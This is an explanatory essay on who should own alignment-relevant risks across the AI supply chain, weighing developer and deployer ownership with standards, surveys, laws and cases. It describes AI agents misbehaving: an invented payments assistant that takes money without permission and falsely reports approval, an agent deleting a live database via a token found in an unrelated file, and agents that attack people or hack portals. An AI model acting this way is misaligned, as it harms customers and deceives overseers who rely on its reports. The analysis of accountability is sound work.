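# Who owns a risk that spans the foundation model supply chain

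## What it means to own a risk, and who is in the supply chain

A foundation model is a large AI model that one firm trains on broad data and other firms use as the base for many products. Many people who use these products never deal with the firm that trained the model. Companies in between train the model further, connect it to data and tools, or put it to work in a bank or a hospital, and all of them shape what the finished product does. If the product deceives a customer or spends money without permission, each company can blame another. The risk owner, a concept from ordinary risk management, is whoever should have been managing that danger beforehand.

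### The risk owner in risk-management standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defined a risk owner in its Guide 73 (2009) as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk", as quoted in a drilling-industry glossary entry, IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner*. ISO's *Risk management* (2021), the final draft of a newer vocabulary, repeats this definition almost word for word. ISO's general guidelines, *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, include a clause on assigning roles and accountabilities. As The Art of Service's *ISO 31000:2018 5.4.3* paraphrases it, top management should identify the individuals who have both accountability and authority for particular risks and tell the whole organisation who they are.

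ISO's definition requires a risk owner to have both accountability for the risk and the authority to manage it. A manager who must answer for a risk but cannot change anything about it does not own it, and neither does an engineer who could fix the problem but does not have to answer for it.

ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and objectives belong to somebody. *Risk Owner*, a glossary entry from the European digital-identity project eSSIF-Lab, infers that whoever owns an objective owns the risk to it. That works tolerably well inside one company but not across several, because a single event threatens different parties' objectives. After an unauthorised payment, for example, a bank may lose its customers' trust, a model developer some sales and the customer a month's rent. ISO wrote its vocabulary for the risks that organisations face, so the customer's loss counts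 only if it affects an objective that some firm has adopted. ISO's definition of an organisation can include a combination of firms, so the vocabulary allows a whole supply chain to have one risk owner, but somebody would have to appoint it.

Organisations keep their risks in a risk register, which lists each risk's causes, event, consequences, controls and owner. *Risk owners and control owners*, a chapter in a professional textbook from Packt, recommends a single owner for each entry, senior enough to provide a budget and approve the response. ISO 31000 defines a control as any measure that maintains or modifies a risk, and ISO cautions that controls do not always have their intended effect.

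Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are applied. Suppose that payment software attempts a wrongful transfer once in 10,000 tasks, and that a clerk who must approve each transfer catches 95% of the wrongful ones. One task in 200,000 then ends in a wrongful transfer. *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the UK Government's risk guide for public bodies, requires the organisation to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable and to take further action if it is not. In a supply chain, this decision is repeated at every step. The residual risk that a developer accepts is the next firm's starting risk, whether or not that firm is told the figure.

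### Work, accountability, authority and liability

The word "responsible" covers four different positions, and a different firm in the supply chain can hold each one. Doing the work is the easiest to pass on. A bank can hire a contractor to test its software, but eSSIF-Lab explicitly states in its entry that an owner who has others carry out the necessary actions remains the owner.

Accountability is the duty to answer for an outcome, and its holder keeps that duty when others take over the work. The political scientist Mark Bovens defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a regulator or an oversight committee. The actor must explain and defend what it did, the forum may question and judge it, and sanctions may follow. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition. The accountable party need not have caused the harm. *Accountability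 in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022) points out that institutions may designate someone for their wealth, their ability to give explanations or their place in a hierarchy.

Authority is the power to change the risk, such as by retraining a model, narrowing a permission, paying for more testing or shutting the system down. Even in official guidance, the person accountable for a risk may not have this authority. The UK Government makes the senior responsible owner of a project accountable for managing risk throughout the project's life, but acknowledges that some risks are beyond that person's control or influence. The Orange Book commits government to placing responsibility with those best able to control a risk, and also tells departments to identify risks whose sources they do not control. A bank that buys an AI system faces a similar tension, because it has to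 list a risk that another firm may be better able to control.

Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or pay a penalty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse liability with responsibility in general, and asking only who must pay leaves out who must answer for the harm. A firm can be liable for a risk it never had the power to reduce, and an insurer can pay for a risk it never managed. A contract clause can also move a loss from one firm to another without moving any of the power to prevent it.

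### The supply chain, step by step

The chain starts with the model developer, the firm that trains the foundation model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In later rounds, the developer trains the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Others keep them private and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a provider's computers and get answers back.

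A fine-tuner changes the model's weights by training it further, usually on a smaller set of examples from one field. An integrator leaves the weights unchanged and builds a working system around the model, adding standing instructions, connections to data, tools such as a payment service, and permissions that limit what the system may do with those tools. A deployer uses the finished system in its own activities and decides which tasks to give it, which staff oversee it, and when to switch it off.

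Other firms work alongside those in this line. Hosts run the computers, and tool suppliers provide the software that the system calls on. Outside testers examine a model or a system to give buyers assurance, meaning evidence that a risk is under control. The table shows each party's usual role, which a contract can widen or narrow.

| Role | Can change | Can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, weights, built-in refusals, terms of access | Its own training and test results; little of the setting in which customers use the model |
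| Fine-tuner | Weights, starting from those it received | Its own examples and tests; little of the original training |
| Integrator | Instructions, tools, data connections, permissions | The design of the whole system; little of how the model came to behave as it does |
| Deployer | Tasks, supervision, approval steps, whether to use the system at all | Daily use and complaints; seldom the model inside |
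| Host | Computing capacity and access to it | Traffic; little of its purpose |
| Tool supplier | Its own tool and the requests the tool accepts | The requests that arrive; not the reasons behind them |
| Outside tester | Nothing directly | Whatever the firms give it access to |

Few products pass through every step. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) distinguishes systems a firm builds in-house, systems that rely on another company's API, and systems a supplier builds or fine-tunes for a customer. One firm may also hold several roles. A developer that sells its own assistant is also an integrator, and a bank that fine-tunes a downloaded model is both fine-tuner and deployer.

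The word "chain" is a simplification. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) models the supply chain as a directed graph, a network of points and arrows, in which a base model provider's design choices affect products that others fine-tune from that model. These connections can extend through several companies. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) mentions exam-proctoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition for sale to universities. Amazon is a fourth party to a university that buys the software, meaning a supplier's supplier with which the university has no contract for the service.

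### How an alignment-relevant risk differs from a software fault

An alignment-relevant risk is the risk that an AI system acts against the intentions of those it serves, for example by deceiving them, exceeding its authority or pursuing the wrong goal. It differs from an ordinary software fault largely in how people find and repair it.

Ordinary software also has many suppliers. Brown cites a count of 97 Python modules that TensorFlow, a toolkit for building AI models, depends on, and researchers who showed that a flaw in a library called numpy could crash TensorFlow applications. Engineers could identify the library at fault and compare its behaviour with what its makers intended, and fixing it would help everyone downstream.

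A tendency to deceive is much harder to locate. It can arise from the weights as a whole rather than from a line of code that an engineer could correct, and it may appear only under certain instructions or with certain tools. Brown observes that AI models are so new, complex and constantly changing that it is difficult even to specify their features precisely, which leaves testers without a full description to check behaviour against. Testing the components separately is not enough either, because statistical guarantees may fail once somebody combines them, as Cobbe and colleagues warn.

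Agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little human intervention. Nguyen and colleagues contrast them with earlier AI tools, which executed strictly defined tasks within controlled limits. Agents add a further difficulty because they can misreport what they have done, which corrupts the records their supervisors would use to find the problem. For example, a payments agent that moves money without permission may record the transfer as approved, whereas an ordinary payment program with a bug that pays an invoice twice leaves both payments in the log.

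The two kinds of problem can combine. For example, an overly broad payment permission is an ordinary configuration error, but it can also let a model's bad tendency cause a loss.

### The problem of many hands

When many people produce a result, it can be hard to find anyone to answer for it. This difficulty is older than AI. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in such different ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson thought that the usual answers, which rely on hierarchical or collective responsibility, distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each person by whether their act or omission was a cause of the outcome, and whether they acted without ignorance or compulsion.

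Much then depends on which excuses to accept, and Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects several. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because it would excuse each person in turn, leaving nobody responsible. An executive can't plead ignorance if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular one. Thompson still concedes that the harm from an oil spill or a banking crisis exceeds the sum of individual faults, even after everyone has taken a fair share of blame.

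His remedy is to designate independent, well-informed overseers in advance. They would be responsible for monitoring an organisation's structure and for changing it or recommending changes, so people would know whom to blame if they failed. Such an overseer is close to a risk owner, but ISO requires a risk owner to have the authority to act, and an overseer who can only recommend changes lacks that authority.

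The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum carried the problem into computing in 1996. Cooper and colleagues, Nissenbaum among them, revisit it as one of her four barriers to accountability. The others are the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable, the blaming of the computer itself, and "ownership without liability", by which software firms keep their property rights and disclaim the harm. (Ownership there means property in the software, not ownership of a risk.)

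Nissenbaum was writing about software that a team, an organisation or a vendor assembled into one product. Cobbe and colleagues argue that AI services are now produced by a group of organisations, each of which keeps control of its own component while the others use it. These organisations may not know of one another, and typically none of them controls the whole. A customer's product may not run without its provider, but a large provider can do without any one customer.

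Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of each firm's view of the supply chain the accountability horizon. A firm knows the companies it deals with directly, perhaps the companies those deal with, and little beyond. The provider does not know the settings in which customers use the model, and the customers do not know how the provider made it. Assessing a risk requires both kinds of knowledge, so they conclude that in many cases no firm knows or controls enough to do it reliably. They base this on an analysis of how such services work, not on a count of failed assessments. They do not propose how to allocate responsibility, but they say that a supplier need not answer for an outcome that its service does not meaningfully affect, and they accept that a single organisation will sometimes be the right one to hold to account.

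Nguyen and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that some arrangements leave nobody able to answer for what happens, however hard people try within them. Their example is an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system. Using an invented human identity, the agent attacked the maintainer of a software project after code it had submitted was rejected, and its operator could not be identified. The researchers found 17 of their 20 conditions of unaccountability in the case. They chose it as a compelling example and scored it with their own questionnaire, so the count doesn't show how common such cases are. Their argument also allows that changing the arrangement itself could solve the problem.

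### The payments assistant

In an invented case, a bank offers small businesses an assistant that pays their invoices. A large developer built the model, a second firm fine-tuned it on banking conversations, and an integrator connected it to the bank's payment system. A bakery owes a supplier £18,000 more than it has in its current account. The assistant takes the missing money from the bakery's tax reserve without authorisation, pays the supplier and reports that the baker approved the transfer. The baker finds out when a tax payment fails.

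Investigators find four causes. The developer's training left the model with a tendency to finish a task and report success even when it lacks permission. The fine-tuner's training weakened the refusals that would probably have restrained this tendency. The integrator let the assistant pay from any of a customer's accounts when it needed access to only one. The bank had stopped requiring a clerk to approve each transfer because customers complained of delays.

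All four meet Thompson's causal test, since the money would probably not have moved if any one of them had been missing. Each is also what ISO calls a risk source, something that can give rise to risk "alone or in combination". But they are not interchangeable, because the clerk or a narrower permission would have stopped the transfer without fixing the tendency to misreport, which could have surfaced in some other task.

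Suppose every firm kept a careful risk register. The developer's head of safety owned "model misleads users" and could have had the model retrained, but did not know that this bank had dropped its approval step. The fine-tuner had an owner for "inaccurate banking answers" but no entry for weakened refusals. The integrator's security lead owned "excessive permissions" and had accepted the wide setting on the understanding that a clerk would check every payment. The bank's head of payments owned "wrongful transfers", with a residual risk of one in 200,000 tasks that depended on the same check. Without that check, the true risk rose twentyfold, to one in 10,000, and no other firm heard of it. Although every entry had an owner, nobody owned the combined risk, unless it fell by default to the head of payments, who could restore the check but could not alter the model.

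There are four main views on who should have owned the risk. The first names the model developer as the owner, and the second names the deployer, here the bank. The third splits ownership by role, roughly as the European Union's AI Act divides legal duties between providers and deployers. In the fourth, one party answers to the baker for the whole loss, then uses a right of recourse to recover some or all of the cost from the other firms that caused the loss.

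## The case for making the model developer the owner

The main argument for making the developer the owner is that the bank or the integrator could have stopped the payments assistant's transfer, but neither could have removed the model's tendency to misreport. Every other product built on the same model had that tendency too.

A developer also knows more about its model than anyone else. It chose the training data and the behaviour to reward, and if it keeps the weights private, outsiders can examine them only with its permission. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), in which a US government agency weighs public comments on AI policy, accepts that developers make critical early decisions and have privileged knowledge. The agency concludes that developers may be best placed to manage certain risks, but it wants deployers to be accountable too.

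A developer that sells access through an API can also repair a fault once for every product that calls the model, by replacing the model on its own servers. A bank that restores an approval step, by contrast, protects only its own customers.

The developer therefore already has most of the authority a risk owner needs over the model's tendency to misreport. It may not be accountable for the effects of that tendency in other firms' products, but naming it the owner would make it accountable for them.

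### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi put this reasoning in economic terms in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, ranks it as the most important book in fifty years on the theory of tort, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. Calabresi wanted accident law to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to prevent accidents that cost less to prevent than to suffer.

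Suppose that 5,000 products share a model that sometimes reports unauthorised actions as approved, and that the flaw costs the customers of each product £2,000 a year, or £10 million in total. The developer could retrain the model for £3 million and prevent 80% of the losses. Each deployer could instead spend £1,500 a year on checks that prevent 95% of them. Over one year, retraining saves £8 million, a net gain of £5 million. The checks save £9.5 million but cost £7.5 million, a net gain of £2 million. The developer is therefore the cheapest cost avoider, even though retraining prevents less of the loss.

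The number of products matters because the developer pays for retraining once, while every new deployer adds to the cost of checks. With these figures, the two remedies are equally good value at 2,500 products, and checks are better value below that. The value of checks also varies by deployer. A bank whose customers would lose £200,000 a year from the flaw should keep its checks even after the retraining, since spending £1,500 on them would prevent £38,000 of the remaining £40,000 in losses.

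A developer has little reason to spend £3 million to save other people £8 million, even though doing so would be efficient. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes using liability to create that incentive. It argues that companies take more risks when others bear the losses, so AI companies should pay for the harm they cause.

Calabresi's test for liability also helps decide who should own a risk, because it selects a party by its power to prevent harm. An owner must also be able to monitor the risk. Segal (2026), in a law article on the cheapest cost avoider, looks for the party that can best observe, evaluate and govern algorithmic risk at scale. Signs of this ability include control over training data, model architecture and monitoring systems, and a view of risk across a whole population. Segal argues that courts pay too much attention to the discretion of people downstream and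 too little to this upstream power. Control over data and architecture clearly points to the developer. Monitoring is less clear, because a developer may see the requests that a bank's software sends without learning which payments turned out to be wrong.

### What 272 experts thought

Many specialists also look to the developer first. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The experts rated only risks they had relevant knowledge of, except when naming their top concerns.

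Saeri and colleagues defined an actor's responsibility for a risk by three things:

- obligation, the extent to which the actor should lead efforts to address the risk;
- capability, the extent to which it has the skills and resources to do so;
- causal influence, the extent to which it causes or contributes to the harm.

The experts combined these into one rating, from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all 24 risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, which the survey grouped together, also received 4 to 5 on most. Saeri and colleagues describe deployers' responsibility as moderate to high across many risks. They describe users' responsibility inconsistently, as at most moderate in the results but "moderate to high" in the discussion. Members of the public whom AI affects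 indirectly received 2 to 3 on most risks.

Two of the 24 risks come close to alignment-relevant risk: misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals in conflict with those of people, and AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or cyber-offence. Both belong to the survey's category of AI system safety, where experts agreed especially often that the developer has high responsibility. On average, the experts put the chance that dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) within five years at 21.5%, or 12% if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. For misalignment, precautions lowered the estimate by 8 percentage points, to 9%.

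Saeri and colleagues argue that for risks like these, measures by deployers and users would come too late or be too small to prevent the most severe harms. That is plausible for a catastrophe, but it does not hold for every smaller loss. A clerk at the bank, for example, would have been in time to save the baker's tax reserve. One panellist, commenting on unreliable AI, held the deployer primarily responsible for matching a system to its use, but still raised the developer's rating because developers do not clearly tell deployers what their models can and cannot do.

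A survey like this can show whom informed people expect to act and how far they agree, but not whether a risk is better managed when the developer owns it. The researchers did not ask which precautions work. They consider disagreement about responsibility largely a matter of values, which more data would not settle. A single rating of 5 could mean that developers ought to act, that they are able to, or that they cause the harm. Experts could also rate several actors highly, so high scores for both developers and governments do not identify a single owner.

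Some experts on the panel nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company, one that builds the most advanced models. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study, and banks, which deploy AI models, stand to gain if responsibility rests with developers. The bank reviewed the study's design but, according to the researchers, did not influence the data or the analysis.

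The experts' high ratings for developers came with a warning about incentives. A developer that slows down to make its model safer puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, while the benefit goes to society at large. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, observed in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that the parties that can do most to reduce the risks are not the most likely to be harmed by them. The researchers conclude that voluntary action by developers is not enough.

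### What three state laws require of developers

Three American states have put part of this view into law. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review, and Illinois's SB 315 on the same day, according to the software distributor Carahsoft. (The European Union also places duties on model providers, within a scheme that divides duties by role.)

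California and New York both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California includes fine-tuning in that total, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes. All three states place further duties on "large" frontier developers, which they identify by revenue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
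|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue of a large developer | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
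| Yearly independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required from 2028 |

New York's amendment to the RAISE Act cut the law's maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue, and the share is smaller for any larger firm. The fines alone are unlikely to make a developer spend heavily on safety.

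The duties resemble those of a risk owner. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three states require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, covering matters such as risk thresholds, review before deployment and the security of model weights. Large developers must also file a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model. Illinois can penalize a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. This makes the developer accountable to the state, but because it writes the framework itself, it has some freedom to promise little.

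Illinois's outside audit has no equivalent in the other two states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reports that large developers must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally. Internal use involves no separate deployer who could share the blame.

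None of this makes the developer the owner of every alignment-relevant risk. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a model's deceptive behaviour is a critical safety incident under the Illinois law if it materially increases catastrophic risk, and loss of control is one if it causes death or bodily injury. A false report about a bakery's invoice would meet neither condition. Even if it did, the baker could not sue under the law, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

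Firms further down the chain have even fewer duties under these laws. New York's law does not treat a company as a frontier developer if it only uses, deploys, licenses, hosts or builds applications on other firms' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The integrator and the bank in the payments case would have no duties under it. Their contracts and other laws would still govern their permissions, approval steps and customer losses.

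### Unforeseen uses and released weights

Critics of this view argue that a developer cannot foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model, or control what happens to weights it has published. NTIA acknowledges that nobody can identify every risk before deployment, that downstream firms may fine-tune a model in ways that make it more dangerous, and that people may use it in ways its makers never intended. One panellist in the Delphi study compared AI to a knife. The panellist argued that if society held manufacturers more responsible than users for knife crime, manufacturers would make blunt knives and determined criminals would switch to clubs.

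The knife comparison suits misuse, in which a person wants to do harm. It fits alignment-relevant risk poorly, because there the system acts against its user's intentions. The assistant took money from the baker's tax reserve without being asked to, and claimed the baker had approved it.

A developer also doesn't need to foresee each use, just as Thompson's executives didn't need to foresee each mistake. A developer that has never heard of the bakery can still run hundreds of simulated jobs to test whether its model claims permission it lacks. The research organisation ARC, in a comment that NTIA cites, wanted tests to go beyond a system's intended use and to give testers access to fine-tuning and other generally available tools. Such tests could reveal before release whether a small amount of extra training removes a model's refusals.

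This view is harder to defend when the developer publishes the model's weights. Its defenders can reply that publication is the developer's own choice, and that a release nobody can reverse calls for more care beforehand. Another panellist likened developers to social media platforms, calling platforms the best point of intervention against misinformation. But a developer cannot withdraw a model that thousands of firms have downloaded the way a platform can delete a post. It can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it. A developer that keeps its model behind an API can manage the tendency for as long as it sells access. A developer that publishes the weights can own the decision to release them and the dangers it could have found by testing, but it no longer has the authority to manage what each copy does.

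## The case for making the deployer the owner

A bank that uses an AI model can stop using it within minutes, whoever built it. The argument for making the deployer the owner starts from this kind of control. In the payments case, the bank chose to offer the assistant, let it handle real money and stopped requiring the clerk's approval. The bank could have reversed any of these decisions without the developer's help and without knowing why the model misreports.

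The deployer also determines how much harm an error can do. A false claim of approval does little damage when the model is drafting meeting notes, but a lot when it is moving money. If the bank's assistant makes 2 million payments a year, the error rates in the earlier example imply about 10 wrongful transfers a year with the clerk and 200 without. The developer could not have calculated either figure because it did not know how many payments the bank handled.

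The bank profits from the assistant too, and if others bear the losses, it has a reason to use the assistant even for jobs where the likely harm exceeds the benefit. A safer model would reduce the harm from each job, but the bank would still decide which jobs to give it. The baker also has an account with the bank and may never have heard of the developer.

In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them that way. A company is responsible for mistakes in summaries its human writers produce, and is bound by contracts its human agents sign. If it could escape these responsibilities by using software instead, it would have a reason to replace its staff with AI even where the AI did the job worse. This is a strong argument for making the bank responsible to the baker, though it doesn't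 rule out making the developer responsible to the bank.

*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) reports that a group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center reaches a similar position using medieval English animal law. The group compares a low-risk system with a clear owner to a Pomeranian. One example is New York City's business chatbot, which told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The company or agency behind such a system would have to fix its mistakes and compensate anyone it harms. The group compares riskier systems to pit bulls, which need closer regulation but still have accountable owners. This only partly supports making the deployer the owner, since the group would hold manufacturers as well as hospitals liable for the riskier systems. The comparison is also imperfect because a developer can change a model behind an API after selling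 access to it, while a breeder can't change a dog after selling it.

### Outsourcing the work but not the responsibility

Financial regulators have long held firms responsible for the work they outsource, whatever the type of supplier. Under SYSC 8, the outsourcing chapter of the UK Financial Conduct Authority's Handbook, a firm that outsources a critical or important function remains fully responsible for its regulatory obligations, and its senior staff cannot delegate their responsibility to the supplier. American banking regulators took the same position in their 2023 guidance on third-party relationships. Without such a rule, a bank could escape supervision by outsourcing, because the regulator licenses and inspects the bank but may have no power over the supplier.

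Under the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) Senior Managers and Certification Regime, senior staff are also personally responsible, alongside the firm, for achieving the outcomes that the regulator requires. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) read the FCA's earlier statements as suggesting that it would be unlikely to accept an AI system's autonomy as a defence. The Mills Review, the FCA's 2026 study of AI in retail finance, was less definite. It warned of a "potential gap" between what AI systems decide and the regulator's ability to identify who is responsible, and left the matter to future reform. In July 2026, all the regulators that Reed and colleagues reviewed were still researching or consulting on guidance for autonomous AI. A senior manager at a British bank can therefore expect to answer for an AI agent without knowing which precautions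 the regulator would consider enough.

Data protection law supports much the same conclusion. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data must comply with the law's principles and be able to show that it does. Reed and colleagues reason that choosing to use an AI agent is a decision about how to process data, so the organisation cannot treat the agent's actions as somebody else's. In the Netherlands, the tax authority's automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, and the tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence, insisting that an organisation takes on regulatory responsibility when it deploys such a system and uses its output.

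These duties are less absolute in practice than on paper. Regulators often go easier on a firm that has followed their guidance, and they find it hard to justify a heavy penalty for an isolated failure when even a good control system can only reduce risk. Reed and colleagues describe the resulting standard as something like due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee. A bank that kept its clerk and still made a wrongful transfer might therefore escape a serious penalty, while one that dropped the clerk because of complaints about delays would find it harder to do so.

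### Autonomy as a defence in court

Two years before the German ruling on Google, Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot for promising a customer a discount that the airline refused to honour. As Schneier recounts, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost. The airline was as responsible for the chatbot's statements as for anything else on its website.

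In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries it shows in search results. Google argued that users could check the answers and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. According to Schneier, the court rejected both arguments and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Google both developed the model and deployed it in search, so the court did not have to choose between holding the developer or the deployer liable. Its reasoning would also apply to a deployer that bought its model from another company, since the summaries would still be part of the deployer's business. But that deployer could blame its supplier, which Google could not do.

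California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not decide which firm is responsible, and defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault. If the payments case arose in California, the bank could still blame the developer's training or the integrator's permissions, but not the assistant itself.

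### The FTC chair and the hammer

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made a similar argument at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes him most fully. Asked about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government health portal, Ferguson refused to talk about agents as if they "break loose" and have desires of their own. He said the audit trails in many such incidents showed that the agents "were instructed to go do things and they did it". He compared an agent to a hammer and said the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences.

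Commentators disagreed about whom the FTC chair's remarks held responsible. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) took them as a warning to businesses that use agents. According to Hennis's *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (2026), Reuters took them to be about developers. Hennis reads them to mean that liability follows the instruction, which often comes from a team inside the deployer. The remarks fit all three readings because OpenAI, like Google, had built the system it was running.

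Ferguson's dissent in the Rytr case gives the deployer view some support. In 2024, the FTC issued an order against Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool, because the tool could generate fake consumer reviews. Ferguson dissented, and the FTC later set the order aside. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive material itself or had reason to know that its users would. But the case concerned misuse by customers, so it has the same limits as the knife comparison.

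Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, points out that the remarks are not law. Other officials have put the responsibility elsewhere. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the same month that the best guarantee of safety was for "the creators" to be liable for what they build. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, legal experts still consider it unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it would be responsible under American law.

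The bigger difficulty is that an agent may do something nobody told it to do. In April 2026 a coding agent was working in a test environment at PocketOS, a small maker of software for car rental businesses. When it hit a problem with its credentials, it looked for a workaround, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. The backups were stored close enough to be lost too. According to Brinsa, this took about nine seconds, and PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules. If liability fell on whoever gave the instruction, PocketOS would have a good defence, because the agent broke the company's instructions.

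Brinsa responds by looking at access as well as instructions. The agent broke its rules but stayed within its access, because the token allowed deletion and the cloud platform did not ask for confirmation. Access supports the deployer view better than instructions do, because although nobody told the payments assistant to use the baker's tax reserve, the bank deployed a system that could. Even so, access rarely depends on one firm. The cloud provider could have required a second step before deletion, and in the payments case the integrator had set the permissions too wide.

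### What a buyer cannot inspect

A deployer may be unable to see the risk it is supposed to own. Reed and colleagues give three reasons. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely to protect commercial secrets. They may not realise they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from how several suppliers' work fits together, and then nobody can find it until the system is in use. Any of these could have kept the bank from seeing that the fine-tuner had weakened the model's refusals.

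Defenders of the view can answer that a firm can often limit a risk without understanding it. The bank could have capped each payment at £5,000, which would have prevented a single transfer from covering the £18,000 shortfall, whatever was wrong with the model. It could have first run the assistant on dummy accounts for a month. If no test or limit made the assistant safe enough, the bank could have declined to offer it. Regulators expect such judgement of banks that buy other technology, and they fined TSB after its 2018 computer migration failed, even though a supplier did much of the work.

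A deployer with a legal duty can also pressure its suppliers. SYSC 8 requires financial firms to make sure an outsourcing provider discloses developments that could materially affect its service, cooperates with the regulator, and gives the firm and its auditors access to data and premises. Outsourcing providers responded by offering special terms for financial customers. But Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist similar promises about agents, because unwanted autonomous actions are hard to predict. A large bank may get such promises anyway, but a small firm like PocketOS has much less bargaining power.

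Owning a risk can even give a deployer a reason not to monitor it closely. Reed and colleagues warn that detailed monitoring produces evidence that a firm knew about a problem, while a firm that monitors little can plead ignorance. The remedy is to hold the deployer responsible for the outcome regardless of what it knew, so that it gains nothing from ignorance. This is harsher on a firm that could not have found the problem even with close monitoring.

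### The moral crumple zone

Within the deployer, blame may fall on whichever employee was closest to the failure. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) recounts that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this the "moral crumple zone" in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the firms behind it.

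In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) found workers in roughly this position. They interviewed 16 people in the United States who regularly used AI systems at work: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. Each interview took place at the person's workplace, lasted about 90 minutes and included a demonstration of the system.

The doctors used AI as an assistant and made the final decision themselves. In finance, an automated system approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to explain its decisions to customers. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. Another recalled two friends in very similar situations, one approved and one refused, and could only apologize to the second. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after medical-insurance problems or natural disasters, circumstances the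 system gave the managers little way to record. In management, the system's output became the default, and staff had to justify departing from it.

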